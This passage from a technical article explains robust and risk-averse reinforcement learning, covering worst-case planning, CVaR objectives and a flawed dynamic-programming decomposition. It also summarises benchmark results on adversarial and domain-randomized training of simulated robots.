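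Experience must also remain relevant to be useful. Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish between an adversary that chooses the probabilities once and one that can change them at every step. Fixed probabilities are easier to estimate from past data, but the resulting planning problem seems hard to solve. Their program therefore protects against changing probabilities, which is at least as cautious. In the example with two models, an adversary that could switch models at each step would make the first observation worthless. A human opponent who noticed what the agent had learned might do this, but a storm doesn't respond to what the agent learns.

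### The cost in data

A planner that learns from samples may also need more of them to find a robust policy than an ordinary one. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies this question for a planner that can use a simulator of the nominal model to sample the result of any action in any state any number of times. From these samples, the planner must find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible. Before this paper, the known upper limits on the number of samples needed were above the requirement for ordinary learning and the lower limits were below it, so nobody could tell which kind of learning needed more samples.

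The answer depends on how the uncertainty set measures distance from the nominal model. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. With a limit of σ = 0.1, for example, the adversary can move up to 0.1 of the total probability from good outcomes to the worst one. Chi-squared divergence adds up (p − q)²/q over all outcomes, where q is the nominal probability of an outcome and p is the adversary's.

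The table below gives the numbers of samples for S states and A actions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column compares them with ordinary learning at γ = 0.99.

| Kind of learning | Samples needed | Compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | – |
| Robust, total variation, σ up to about 1 − γ | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | the same |
| Robust, total variation, larger σ | SA / ((1 − γ)²σε²) | 10 times fewer at σ = 0.1 |
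| Robust, chi-squared, σ about 1 | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 100 times more |

So with total variation, robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, and it can need far fewer. One reason is that the adversary can push the agent towards the worst state at every step, so the agent's present state has less effect on its distant future, as if the planner were looking less far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the values of two states can differ by up to 100 in an ordinary problem, but by only about 9 in a robust one with σ = 0.1. A planner needs fewer samples to estimate values that vary less, but the policy it finds is designed for a much harsher environment.

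Chi-squared sets can make rare events very important. Suppose a disaster has a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000. With σ = 1, the adversary can raise this to about 1 in 100, but it cannot raise a nominal probability of zero. The planner therefore needs tens of thousands of samples to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from zero and learn whether to prepare for a 1% risk or none at all. With total variation, the adversary could add the same amount of probability in both cases.

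Shi and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that match for total variation, apart from logarithmic factors. For chi-squared sets, the bounds match when the set's size σ is about 1. At other sizes, the gap between them grows at most polynomially with 1/(1 − γ).

These results take σ as given. If the only uncertainty comes from limited data about the real system, a planner can use the data to choose the size of the uncertainty set, as Nilim and colleagues did with their storm counts. The planner's guarantee then holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. When the data come from a simulator, more samples improve the estimate of the simulator's behavior but don't show how far it differs from the real world. The designer then has to choose σ on other grounds, and often picks it by hand.

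## Conditional value at risk and an algorithm that proved wrong

A robust planner guards against wrong probabilities. Even when the probabilities are right, though, a policy with a good average outcome can occasionally end in disaster. To guard against this, a planner can choose the policy with the highest conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome in the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x.

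Suppose policy A returns 10 in 95% of cases and −100 in the other 5%, while policy B always returns 3. A's mean is 4.5. Its worst 10% of cases are the 5% that return −100 and another 5% that return 10, so their average, the CVaR at 10%, is −45. B's mean and CVaR are both 3. Choosing B over A lowers the mean by 1.5 and raises the CVaR by 48.

The fraction, α, sets how cautious the planner is. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean and the planner prefers A. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome. In this example, the planner prefers B at any α below about 79%.

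A simpler measure, value at risk, is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction. For policy A at 10% it is 10, and it would still be 10 if the disaster lost a million instead of 100. CVaR takes the size of the disaster into account.

### Two ways to compute a tail average

In 2000, Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev gave a formula for CVaR that avoids sorting the outcomes:

CVaR(X) = max over η of ( η − E[max(η − X, 0)] / α )

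Here X is the return, η is a threshold, and the expectation E is the average shortfall below that threshold. For policy A at α = 10%, a threshold of 0 gives −50 and a threshold of 20 gives −135. The best threshold, 10, gives 10 − 5.5/0.1 = −45, because the return falls short by 110 in 5% of cases, which makes the average shortfall over all cases 5.5.

The second way is to reweight the probabilities. An imaginary adversary tries to make the average as low as possible. It may multiply the probability of each outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At α = 10% it can raise the chance of −100 from 5% to 50%, which makes the average 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10, again −45.

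The two calculations always agree. Maximizing CVaR at 10% to limit the effect of bad luck therefore gives the same policy as guarding against probabilities that are too low by a factor of up to ten. Grand-Clément accordingly includes risk-averse Markov decision processes among the relatives of robust ones. But CVaR doesn't protect against events to which the model assigns zero probability, because ten times zero is still zero.

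Ronald Howard and James Matheson had proposed a different objective in 1972. Their planner maximizes −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)], where a larger β means more caution. With β = 0.001, policy A is worth 4.2, which still beats B. With β = 0.01, it is worth only 0.45. This objective is convenient because past gains don't affect which option is best. The exponential of a sum is a product, so past gains multiply the figures for every option by the same factor. But "the worst 10% of cases" is much easier to explain to a passenger or a patient than a β of 0.01.

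### After a loss, the gamble is right

With CVaR, past gains and losses do matter. Suppose the planner maximizes the average of the worst 10% of final totals, and has a 5% chance of losing 200 before it chooses between A and B.

| After losing 200 | After no loss | CVaR of the total at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | −97 |
| A | A | −145 |
| B | A | −145.75 |
| A | B | −96.25 |

The best policy is to choose the gamble, A, after the loss and play safe otherwise. Once the planner has lost 200, every possible total is in the worst tenth, where only the mean counts, and A has the higher mean. If it has lost nothing, choosing A would add disasters to the worst tenth. The planner therefore stops being careful once things have gone badly enough, which can be an uncomfortable property in a safety measure.

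Ordinary dynamic programming stores one value and one best action for each state. It can't represent this policy, because the state is the same in both situations and only the past differs.

One way around the problem is to apply CVaR afresh at each step, which researchers call nested risk. CVaR of the complete return is static risk. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, note that nested risk fits dynamic programming but need not measure the tail of the total return, and that it often leads to overly conservative behaviour. Repeating policy A many times, with independent results, shows how large the difference can become:

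| Rounds | Mean of A | Static CVaR of A at 10% | Nested CVaR of A at 10% | Total from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | −45 | −45 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | −119 | −450 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4,500 | about 3,130 | −45,000 | 3,000 |

Over 1,000 rounds the losses largely average out, so even the worst tenth of totals under A is better than B on average. A planner using static risk therefore chooses A. With nested risk it chooses B however many rounds there are, and gives up a third of the mean for no benefit. This happens because nested risk lets the adversary multiply a probability by up to ten in every round, as if every round were unlucky, while static risk limits it to a single factor of ten over the whole history. The losses average out only if they are independent and the planner can survive them.

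### Remembering the total

In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed how to optimize static CVaR exactly by adding the running total to the state. Under Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, for a fixed threshold η, the planner only has to minimize the average shortfall of the final total below η. If the state includes the total so far, this is an ordinary Markov decision process. The planner solves it for different thresholds and keeps the one that gives the best CVaR.

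In the example above, the best threshold is 3. After a loss of 200, policy A leaves an average shortfall of 198.5 and B leaves 200, so A is better. After no loss, A leaves an average shortfall of 5.15 and B leaves zero, so B is better. The program can now choose A in the first situation and B in the second because it treats them as different states.

Tracking the running total makes the problem much larger. The total can be any number, so a program has to divide its range into a grid and compute a value for every combination of state and grid point. The right range also depends on the task's rewards. Many researchers considered this too inefficient and looked for something more compact to store than the total.

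### Remembering the risk level instead

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, published by Yinlam Chow and three coauthors in 2015, seemed to provide it. Their method, the risk-level decomposition, starts from the adversary's budget. If the adversary can multiply probabilities by ten over the whole history and uses a factor of two on the first step, it has a factor of five left. Equivalently, the risk level has risen from 10% to 20%. The program therefore only has to track the current state and risk level. Since risk levels lie between 0 and 1, the same grid of risk levels works for any task.

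The underlying equation came from Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler. With p(s) for the probability of reaching state s next and w(s) for the weight that the adversary gives it, the equation is

CVaR at level α = min over w of Σ w(s) × (CVaR from s at level α w(s)/p(s)),

where the weights add up to 1 and no new risk level exceeds 1. This holds for any fixed policy. Chow and his coauthors went further and let the program choose the best action separately for every state and risk level. A single computation would then give the best policy for every degree of caution, provided that the grid was fine enough.

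Many researchers adopted the method and extended it to the safety analysis of control systems, to faster learning algorithms and to agents uncertain about their model. One group used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles among human drivers. Several papers offered proofs that it finds the best policy.

Eight years later, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm may not find an optimal policy, however fine the grid. They thank Chow for the comments that inspired their work.

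### A value of 4 where the best is 0

Their counterexample has only one decision. An agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0, or a gamble with a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The agent aims to maximize its average reward over the worst half of cases.

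If the agent plays safe, the worst half of cases are those that start in state 1, and the reward in all of them is 0. If it gambles, the reward is −50 in 20% of all cases, 10 in 50% and 100 in 30%. The worst half then averages (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the risk-level program gives 4.

The table shows the value of each action for several choices of the weight that the adversary puts on state 1.

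| Weight on state 1 | Gamble | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The gamble looks excellent in the last row because the adversary has used its whole budget to send the agent to state 1. It has none left to make the gamble turn out badly, so the gamble is valued at its ordinary mean of 40.

In the correct CVaR calculation, the planner chooses an action first, and the adversary then picks the worst row for that action. The worst row is −14 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action, so the answer is 0. In the risk-level program, the adversary picks a row first, and the planner then chooses the better action in that row, so the lowest value the adversary can reach is 4. But a real agent in state 1 can't adjust its action to the adversary's weight, because the adversary is only a device for calculating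 an average.

Pflug and Pichler's equation still holds when the policy is fixed, because there is then no choice to put in the wrong order. Hau and colleagues suspect this is why earlier researchers missed the problem.

In this first example only the calculated value is wrong, but Hau and colleagues also give one in which the program selects a bad action. Again there are two equally likely starting states, and the agent's goal is the highest average over the worst half of cases. State 2 gives a reward of 200. In state 1, one action gives 0, another gives either 400 or −100 with equal probability, and a third is a different gamble. The 400-or-−100 gamble is best, with a CVaR of 50. The program calculates a value of 100 and selects another action, whose true CVaR is 0.

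Changing the rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large, and examples exist for every α strictly between 0 and 1. These examples are constructed, and nobody has established how often the error matters in practical problems.

### Which way the error goes

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to the way a policy can depend on the risk level. They define the evaluation gap as the program's value for a policy minus the policy's true CVaR, and prove that it is never negative. So when the program is wrong, it overestimates how well the policy does in bad cases, which is dangerous in a method meant to provide safety.

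In the second example, the program's policy for state 1 takes the action with reward 0 at risk levels up to 0.5, and the third action above that. The agent reaches state 1 at level 0.5, so it gets 0. The worst half of cases consists entirely of visits to state 1, and the adversary would have to raise the risk level to 1 to put all the weight on them. But at that level the program evaluates state 1 using the third action, which is better when the adversary has no budget left. The program therefore never evaluates the real worst case, in which the agent keeps taking the action with reward 0.

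Godbout and Durand prove that the gap disappears exactly when some true worst case can be described by risk levels that agree with the policy's own actions. This is always possible for policies that ignore the risk level, and it is possible for some that don't. In the same example, a policy that takes the 400-or-−100 gamble at levels of 0.5 and above has a calculated value and a true CVaR that are both 50. A user can't easily tell which policies have a gap, though, because checking currently requires calculating the policy's CVaR by another method.

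They also show that a single policy can't be optimal for every degree of caution under this decomposition. In this example, the best action in state 1 depends on the initial α. Below 0.375 it is the action that gives a reward of 0, from 0.375 to 0.6875 it is the gamble between 400 and −100, and above 0.6875 it is the third action. But initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a risk level of 0.5 in state 1, so a policy based only on the state and the risk level can't choose the best action for all three. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution when using this decomposition.

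Hau and colleagues found mixed results for the other risk measures they examined. For value at risk, a similar decomposition does find the best policy. It maximizes over both the way the risk level is divided and the actions, so the order of the two steps makes no difference. Unfortunately, value at risk does not account for the size of a disaster.

A 2022 decomposition of entropic value at risk, a measure based on the same exponentials as Howard and Matheson's objective, fails even when there are no actions to choose. If a reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, the decomposition gives 1/3 at a risk level of 75%, while the correct value is about 0.14. Hau and colleagues give a correct equation for evaluating a fixed policy, but using it to choose actions leads to the same problem as with CVaR.

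### Rewarding each step for the shortfall it removes

Bäuerle and Ott's method avoids this flaw because it tracks the running total instead of the risk level. But it is awkward for programs that learn by trial and error. All the reward comes at the end, when the program compares the final total with the threshold, so it gets no immediate sign of which steps helped.

The problem is worse in tasks that never end, because value iteration usually starts with a guess of zero everywhere, and Muni and colleagues show that Bäuerle and Ott's update then stays at zero. It reaches the correct values only from starting guesses of a special, unbounded form, which is hard to maintain in a neural network.

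Their replacement rewards each step by the amount it reduces the shortfall. If the agent is 100 short of its threshold and earns 30, it gets a reward of 30. If it then loses 10, it gets −10. Once it is above the threshold, further gains bring no reward. Leaving discounting aside, these rewards add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one. For a given threshold, the initial shortfall is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. The new update converges from any bounded starting guess.

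The program computes values for all starting thresholds at once, then finds the best threshold for each α. One run therefore covers every degree of caution, which the risk-level method was supposed to do but could not.

The grid still limits its accuracy. Muni and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α), where Δ is the grid spacing and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 0, and about 5,000 grid points from −10 to 10, the error is at most 0.36 at α = 10% but could reach 3.6 at α = 1%. Protecting against rarer outcomes therefore requires a finer grid and more computation.

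The learning version of the program doesn't necessarily need more experience. After each observed step, it updates the values for every possible running total, since it can calculate what each new total would have been. With 5,000 grid points, one observed step gives 5,000 updates.

Two other methods proposed in 2026 have different drawbacks. According to Muni and colleagues, Kim and Min's method has to learn two functions, one for the value of the tail and one for its probability, and works only for tasks with a fixed length. The method by Bäuerle and two coauthors tracks the whole distribution of returns but still gives its reward only at the end.

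### The long way round the craters

Muni and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot crossing a grid with craters. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 10 points each time it enters a crater. It sometimes moves in a direction other than the one selected, so any path beside a crater is risky. They trained programs with ten random seeds and simulated 10,000 journeys for each policy, with α ranging from 1% to 100%.

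As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and its worst journeys became less bad. At small values of α, the cautious policies had a better CVaR than the policy that maximized the mean. The main change came at an α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot began to choose a longer route instead of a corridor at the bottom of the map. One version of the program was given the map's probabilities, while the other learned the value of each action from experience without them. The two versions agreed closely except near the α at which the route changed.

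In a simplified version of this choice, the short route takes 10 steps and has a 10% chance of one crater, while the long route takes 14 steps and is safe. Ignoring discounting, the mean return is −11 for the short route and −14 for the long one. At α = 10%, the CVaR is −20 for the short route and −14 for the long one. The detour therefore gives up 3 points of mean return to gain 6 in the tail, and it has the better CVaR only when α is below 25%.

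Discounting gives the robot less reason to avoid a crater late in the journey than one near the start. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the penalty for a crater 100 steps away to 37% of its full value. This may be reasonable for fuel, but a late breakdown damages the robot as much as an early one.

### Learning only from the failures

Larger problems usually have too many states to list in a table. Policy-gradient methods adjust a neural network's parameters directly, making actions more likely if they led to good returns. To optimize CVaR at 5%, the simplest version runs, say, 1,000 trials and learns only from the worst 50. It discards the other 95%, so it must run 20 times as many trials to learn from the same number as a method that uses them all.

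*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ido Greenberg and three coauthors (2022), describes a further problem called blindness to success. Suppose a robot is learning to cross a gap, and a trial returns −100 if it falls and 50 if it gets across. At first it falls in 90% of trials. The worst 5% are then all falls, so the program never learns from the trials in which the robot got across. Even if the robot improved until it fell in only 10% of trials, its CVaR at 5% would still be −100. The CVaR would not rise until the robot fell in fewer than 5% of trials.

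To address this, Greenberg and his coauthors start with a large α, so that the program learns from successes too, and reduce it during training. Others cap the highest returns. Muni and colleagues point out that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR are also limited to policies that depend only on the current state. The best policy may also depend on the past, as in the example with the loss of 200.

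A separate family of algorithms learns the distribution of returns and chooses the action with the best tail at each step. In 2022 Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik showed that the resulting policy can fail to be optimal for either static or nested CVaR, although the method seems to avoid discarding data.

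## Robust reinforcement learning on simulated robots

Walking robots have too many states for robust value iteration, so their policy is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error from rewards, for example for forward speed. This takes millions of steps and many falls, so most of it happens in a simulator.

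The simulator is then the nominal model, and it never exactly matches the real robot, which may be heavier or have weaker motors or noisier sensors. Such a difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called distribution shift. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected more than sixty simulated tasks for measuring its effects. In one test they added random noise to the sensor readings or commands of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner trained with standard algorithms. Returns fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the robot had trained without it.

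Training with disturbances therefore helps a robot cope with them. Published experiments give conflicting results on whether it also makes the robot perform worse in normal conditions.

### Pushes, altered bodies and false readings

In adversarial training, a second neural network learns to disrupt the robot. The standard example is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and three coauthors published in 2017. The adversary observes the state and chooses a force to apply to the robot, up to a fixed limit. Its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. The two networks train in turns, starting with the robot's, each against the latest version of the other. The adversary learns to push when the robot is balancing on one foot, which a random push would rarely do.

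The limit on the force has a large effect. If the disturbances are too strong, the robot never succeeds and so has nothing to learn from. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested RARL along with many other methods. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, their adversary could push the foot with up to 5 newtons from the start. In a car-racing task, one version of the adversary applied no force for the first 300,000 steps, and after that it applied force only half of the time.

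Domain randomization changes the robot's physical parameters between episodes. For the walking robots, Chen and colleagues multiplied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1 at the start of each episode and then held them fixed. The policy usually doesn't receive these factors as inputs, so it has to work reasonably well with all of them. Unlike RARL, this method improves average performance over a range of conditions and gives no special weight to the worst one.

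The third approach protects against false sensor readings. At each state the robot visits, the training program searches for a slightly altered reading, within a chosen distance ε of the true one, that changes the robot's commands as much as possible. It then adds a penalty for that change to the training objective, a form of regularization that teaches the policy to give similar commands for similar readings. Another method, ATLA, trains an adversary to choose the false readings, much as RARL trains one to choose forces. The variant ATLA-SA combines the adversary with the penalty and gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps. This memory lets the policy detect a persistent disturbance and adjust to it, so it does not have to be equally cautious all the time.

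### Fourteen robust methods against six ordinary ones

Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. They trained each method five times, froze the policies and tested them in 220 disturbed settings. Half of the settings tested online methods, which learn by interacting with the simulator, and half tested offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. To compare tasks, they converted returns to a scale on which a random policy usually scores 0 and a strong reference 100.

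On average, the robust methods scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points more under the strongest. Both groups got worse as the disturbances grew. The narrowing lead makes sense for domain randomization, at least on the walking robots, which trained with changes of up to 10% but were tested with changes of up to 40% to gravity, bodies and motors. Only the mildest test level was within the training range.

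Part of the lead came from the algorithms underneath. Some robust methods are additions to a strong standard algorithm, while the average for the standard group also includes weak ones. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared methods directly with the algorithms they were built on, where a match existed:

| Type of robust method | Lead over the average standard method | Lead over its own base algorithm (95% interval) |
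|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, changes the environment | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changes the learning | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

The online methods keep more than half of their lead in this fairer comparison. For two of the three offline types, the interval includes zero. The offline methods may add so little protection because a robot that learns only from recordings can't practise with disturbances nobody recorded.

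The comparison in the second column is also uneven, because ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm they build on, trained for 2 million. Some of ATLA's lead may come from the extra training. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that reuses stored experience, trained for 1 million steps both with and without domain randomization, so that comparison doesn't have this problem.

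### Protection against the wrong thing

The kind of disturbance a method trains on is a poor guide to the range of disturbances it will protect against. Chen and colleagues tested methods against 22 kinds of disturbance on Hopper. Domain randomization with SAC, which trains with altered bodies, did best when the physics changed, but also when commands arrived late. ATLA-SA, which trains with false readings, did best with false readings, but also when something altered the commands. Among the offline methods, the best one varied with the source of disturbance. These results come from a single robot, and Chen and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on the task and the exact disturbance.

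Combined disturbances were much harder to handle. For Hopper, Chen and colleagues changed the friction, mass and motor strength, occasionally pushed the torso with a force of 119 newtons, added noise to the commands and delayed them by 8 to 16 milliseconds. For a robot arm that pushes an object, they varied the mass of the arm's parts from 0.03 to 32 times normal, changed several other properties and moved the goal by 25 centimetres. They tested only the strongest online method and the strongest offline one, and both fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

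Changes to the physics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Late commands alone cut the walking score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that corrects itself too late falls over. Moving the goal cut the arm's score by about a quarter.

### Normal returns before and after

These averages cover only disturbed conditions, so they measure what robust training gains but not what it loses. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports both for four simulated robots. It compares ordinary PPO with four versions that protect against false readings. SA-PPO uses the penalty described above, RADIAL-PPO uses mathematical bounds on how far the network's output can change, and WocaR-PPO estimates the worst return an attack could cause. The paper introduces the fourth, CAR-PPO.

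The table shows how each method's normal return differs from PPO's, so a negative number means that robustness lowered the normal return. The last two columns give the average return under the most damaging of six types of attack.

| Robot | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO | CAR-PPO | PPO, worst attack | CAR-PPO, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +14% | +6% | +18% | +20% | 79 | 1,652 |
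| Walker2d | +5% | −45% | −9% | +3% | 336 | 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | −5% | −6% | −6% | 0% | −213 | 4,860 |
| Ant | 0% | −19% | −24% | −7% | −3,107 | 3,099 |

The normal return fell in nine of the sixteen cases and rose in seven, with a median loss of about 3%. With CAR-PPO, it fell only on Ant, a four-legged robot, where it dropped by 7% while the return under attack improved from very poor to decent. On HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO's return under the worst attack was almost as high as its return without any attack.

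Giving up performance does not guarantee protection. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, RADIAL-PPO lost 45% of its normal return, and the worst attack still reduced its return to 426, compared with 336 for ordinary PPO. The robot had mostly become worse, though a designer who saw only the lower normal return might think it had become cautious.

The results in the table also depend on how thoroughly the testers searched for damaging disturbances. Under random noise with the same maximum size as the attacks, ordinary PPO scored 2,923 on Hopper, close to its undisturbed return of 3,081. The worst attack reduced its return to 79. Gu and colleagues found a similar difference on Ant, where false readings chosen by a large language model did more harm than random noise from the same range. A robot can therefore look robust in tests with random noise and still fail against an opponent.

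Li and colleagues also tested their method on Atari video games, where the observations are images. In RoadRunner, the robust agent, CAR-DQN, scored 49,398 without attacks, while an ordinary agent scored 41,492. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range reduced the ordinary agent's score to zero and left the robust agent's unchanged. But the robust agent had trained only against changes of that size, and its score fell to 15,592 when the attack could change pixels by five times as much.

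### When the adversary is too strong

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found drawbacks in the usual kind of adversarial training. They took a HalfCheetah policy that had trained normally for 20 million steps and trained it for another 30 million against false readings. Policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength were robust at that strength but much less so at others. Training against random strengths gave broader protection, but both methods did worse in normal conditions than the paper's proposed alternative.

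They illustrate the problem with the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge. In an open field, the robot can recover even if an adversary hides almost everything from it, but on the bridge the same attack makes it fall off, no matter how well it has trained. A robust policy should learn to take another route if there is one. If the bridge is the only way across, training against an attack this strong only teaches the robot that every action fails. In a small grid world, a standard robust planner with a large uncertainty set stopped going to the goal because it rated every path there as too dangerous.

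Their solution is to adjust the strength of the attack to the situation. Suppose the best possible return from some state is 100 without attacks and 0 under the worst attack. With α = 0.6, the adversary may use only attacks that would still let a well-adapted robot get a return of at least 60. The adversary can therefore attack strongly in the field but only weakly on the bridge.

The setting also works as an exchange rate between normal and worst-case performance. Schott and colleagues show that the best action changes to a safer one roughly when

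gain in the worst case > α/(1 − α) × loss in normal conditions.

Clausewitz's traveller can use the same rule. If his chance of getting through may be as low as 0.5, staying at the inn gives up 2 points of nominal value and gains 1 in the worst case. He stays if α = 0.3, which requires a gain of at least 0.86, but rides on if α = 0.6, which requires 3. If his chance may be as low as 0.2, the gain is 4 and he stays with either setting. The rule also stops him from giving up 2 points for a gain of 0.1, as he would under the pure worst-case rule.

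On HalfCheetah, settings between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well and 0.6 worked best. The policy trained at 0.6 earned more reward in normal conditions than policies trained against fixed or random attack strengths, and it was more robust over the whole range of attacks. At some attack strengths, a policy trained for exactly that strength did slightly better. The evidence is limited to one robot attacked with false readings, with three training runs per setting. The method also needs extra networks to estimate how much each attack would hurt, whereas the theory assumes exact values.

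Li and colleagues found a similar problem in their own experiments. Their training program gives more weight to the observations with the largest errors, and a setting controls how much more. In RoadRunner, a moderate setting gave a normal score of about 49,500. At the extreme setting, where the program learned only from the worst example in each batch, the score dropped to about 25,200. Li and colleagues attribute this to wasted experience, since the program ignored every other example. The same extreme setting did little harm in the three other games.

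### How robustness can come free

No robust policy can do better in normal conditions than the best possible policy for those conditions. So when a robust agent beats an ordinarily trained one by 20% in those conditions, the ordinary agent was not very close to the best policy.

On HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues' ordinary PPO agent earned 5,048 and their robust one 5,053, while the expert reference that Chen and colleagues use for this robot earned 12,135. Both agents would score about 43 out of 100 on Chen and colleagues' scale, although the two groups may have used different versions of the simulator. An agent this far below the expert reference can become more robust without becoming slower. Schott and colleagues' policy may have had more performance to lose, because it had trained normally for 20 million steps, ten times as long as CAR-PPO, and used SAC, which Chen and colleagues found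 generally better than PPO on walking robots.

Unequal training can produce the same effect. In the Atari experiments, the robust agents started from a standard agent trained for 6 million steps, then trained for 4.5 million more. If they were compared with that same standard agent, as seems likely, they had 75% more training.

The choice of settings also matters. Li and colleagues tried CAR-PPO on Walker2d with three settings for one version of the program. The normal returns were 3,247, 4,755 and 3,400, and the returns under the worst attack were 1,098, 4,303 and 1,362. The published result is the second. With the other two settings, the normal return would have been 26% to 30% lower than PPO's. Normal and worst-case returns rose and fell together, so the differences seem to come from how well the training went rather than from a trade-off between them.

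Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance during training can also improve overall performance. In their tests on Walker2d, PCRPO, a method for learning under safety limits, did better with random noise in its commands or its safety feedback than without it. A robot that practises only in perfect conditions may learn to depend on details that don't matter, and noise makes those details less useful. Too much noise would also hide the details that do matter.

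### When one policy is best in both conditions

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why robustness need not lower normal performance. Suppose an attack can change what the robot observes but never enough to change which action is best. A policy that always chooses the best action for the observation then also chooses the best action for the true state. The attack doesn't reduce its performance, so the best normal policy is also the most robust one.

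Ordinary training still produces fragile policies because it minimizes the average error, which can be small even when a policy makes mistakes in many places. For example, a robot's state might be a number between 0 and 1, and its policy might be wrong only in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00001 wide. The policy is then wrong in 0.1% of states, but every state is within about 0.005 of a mistake. An adversary that can shift the robot's reading of its state by that much can cause an error anywhere. Li and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the average error is. Their training method therefore tries to reduce the largest error, and removing the intervals where the policy is wrong improves it in both conditions.

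The theory leaves out states where a small change alters the best action. Li and colleagues argue that these make up a negligible part of the state space in complex tasks, but even a small part can matter a great deal. The middle of Schott and colleagues' bridge is tiny compared with the field, but a robot that has to cross the bridge will pass through it every time, and a slight error about its position there can change which way it should step. The affected region also grows with the size of the attack, so robustness is most likely to come without reducing performance when the possible disturbances are small.

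The size of a change to an image doesn't always indicate how dangerous it is. Chen and colleagues tested a policy that controls a two-armed robot using camera images and written instructions. Heavy blur changed the images by only 13% but reduced performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and had almost no effect. An uncertainty set that limits the total change in the image would count the brightness change as more severe than the blur.

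### A small correction to the balance

Even when the best normal policy and the most robust one differ, the first bit of protection may require giving up very little. Suppose a robot's lean carries over from one moment to the next, and random pushes with a variance of 1 add to it. At each moment the robot corrects a fraction k of its lean. The aim is to keep the average of the squared lean plus the squared correction as low as possible. If a is the factor by which an uncorrected lean grows, this average penalty is

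(1 + k²) / (1 − (a − k)²).

Under the nominal model, a is 1. With a heavy load that the designer didn't expect, a is 1.5.

| Correction k | Penalty in normal conditions | Penalty with the heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (best in normal conditions) | 1.62 | 6.22 |
| 0.7 | 1.64 | 4.14 |
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 3.22 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 1.1 | 2.23 | 2.63 |

Raising k from 0.618 to 0.7 increases the normal penalty by only about 1% and cuts the penalty with the heavy load by a third. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 increases the normal penalty by 12% and barely reduces the penalty with the load. Small changes near the best normal setting have little effect on normal performance because the normal penalty curve is flat at its lowest point, but they can greatly affect performance with the load because that curve is steep there.

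A robot can make many small adjustments as it walks or balances, while the traveller could only stay or ride on. Robustness therefore probably reduces performance less in experiments with simulated walking robots than it would in an operation that depends on a few large choices.

### Opening the drawer within the joint limits

All of these comparisons measure robustness by reward. Chen and colleagues also tested an arm that opens a drawer, and there they measured safety as well as reward. The arm received penalty points for breaching limits on its joints, and an episode counted as safe if the total was no more than 20. The tests included friction, masses, damping and delays outside the ranges used in training.

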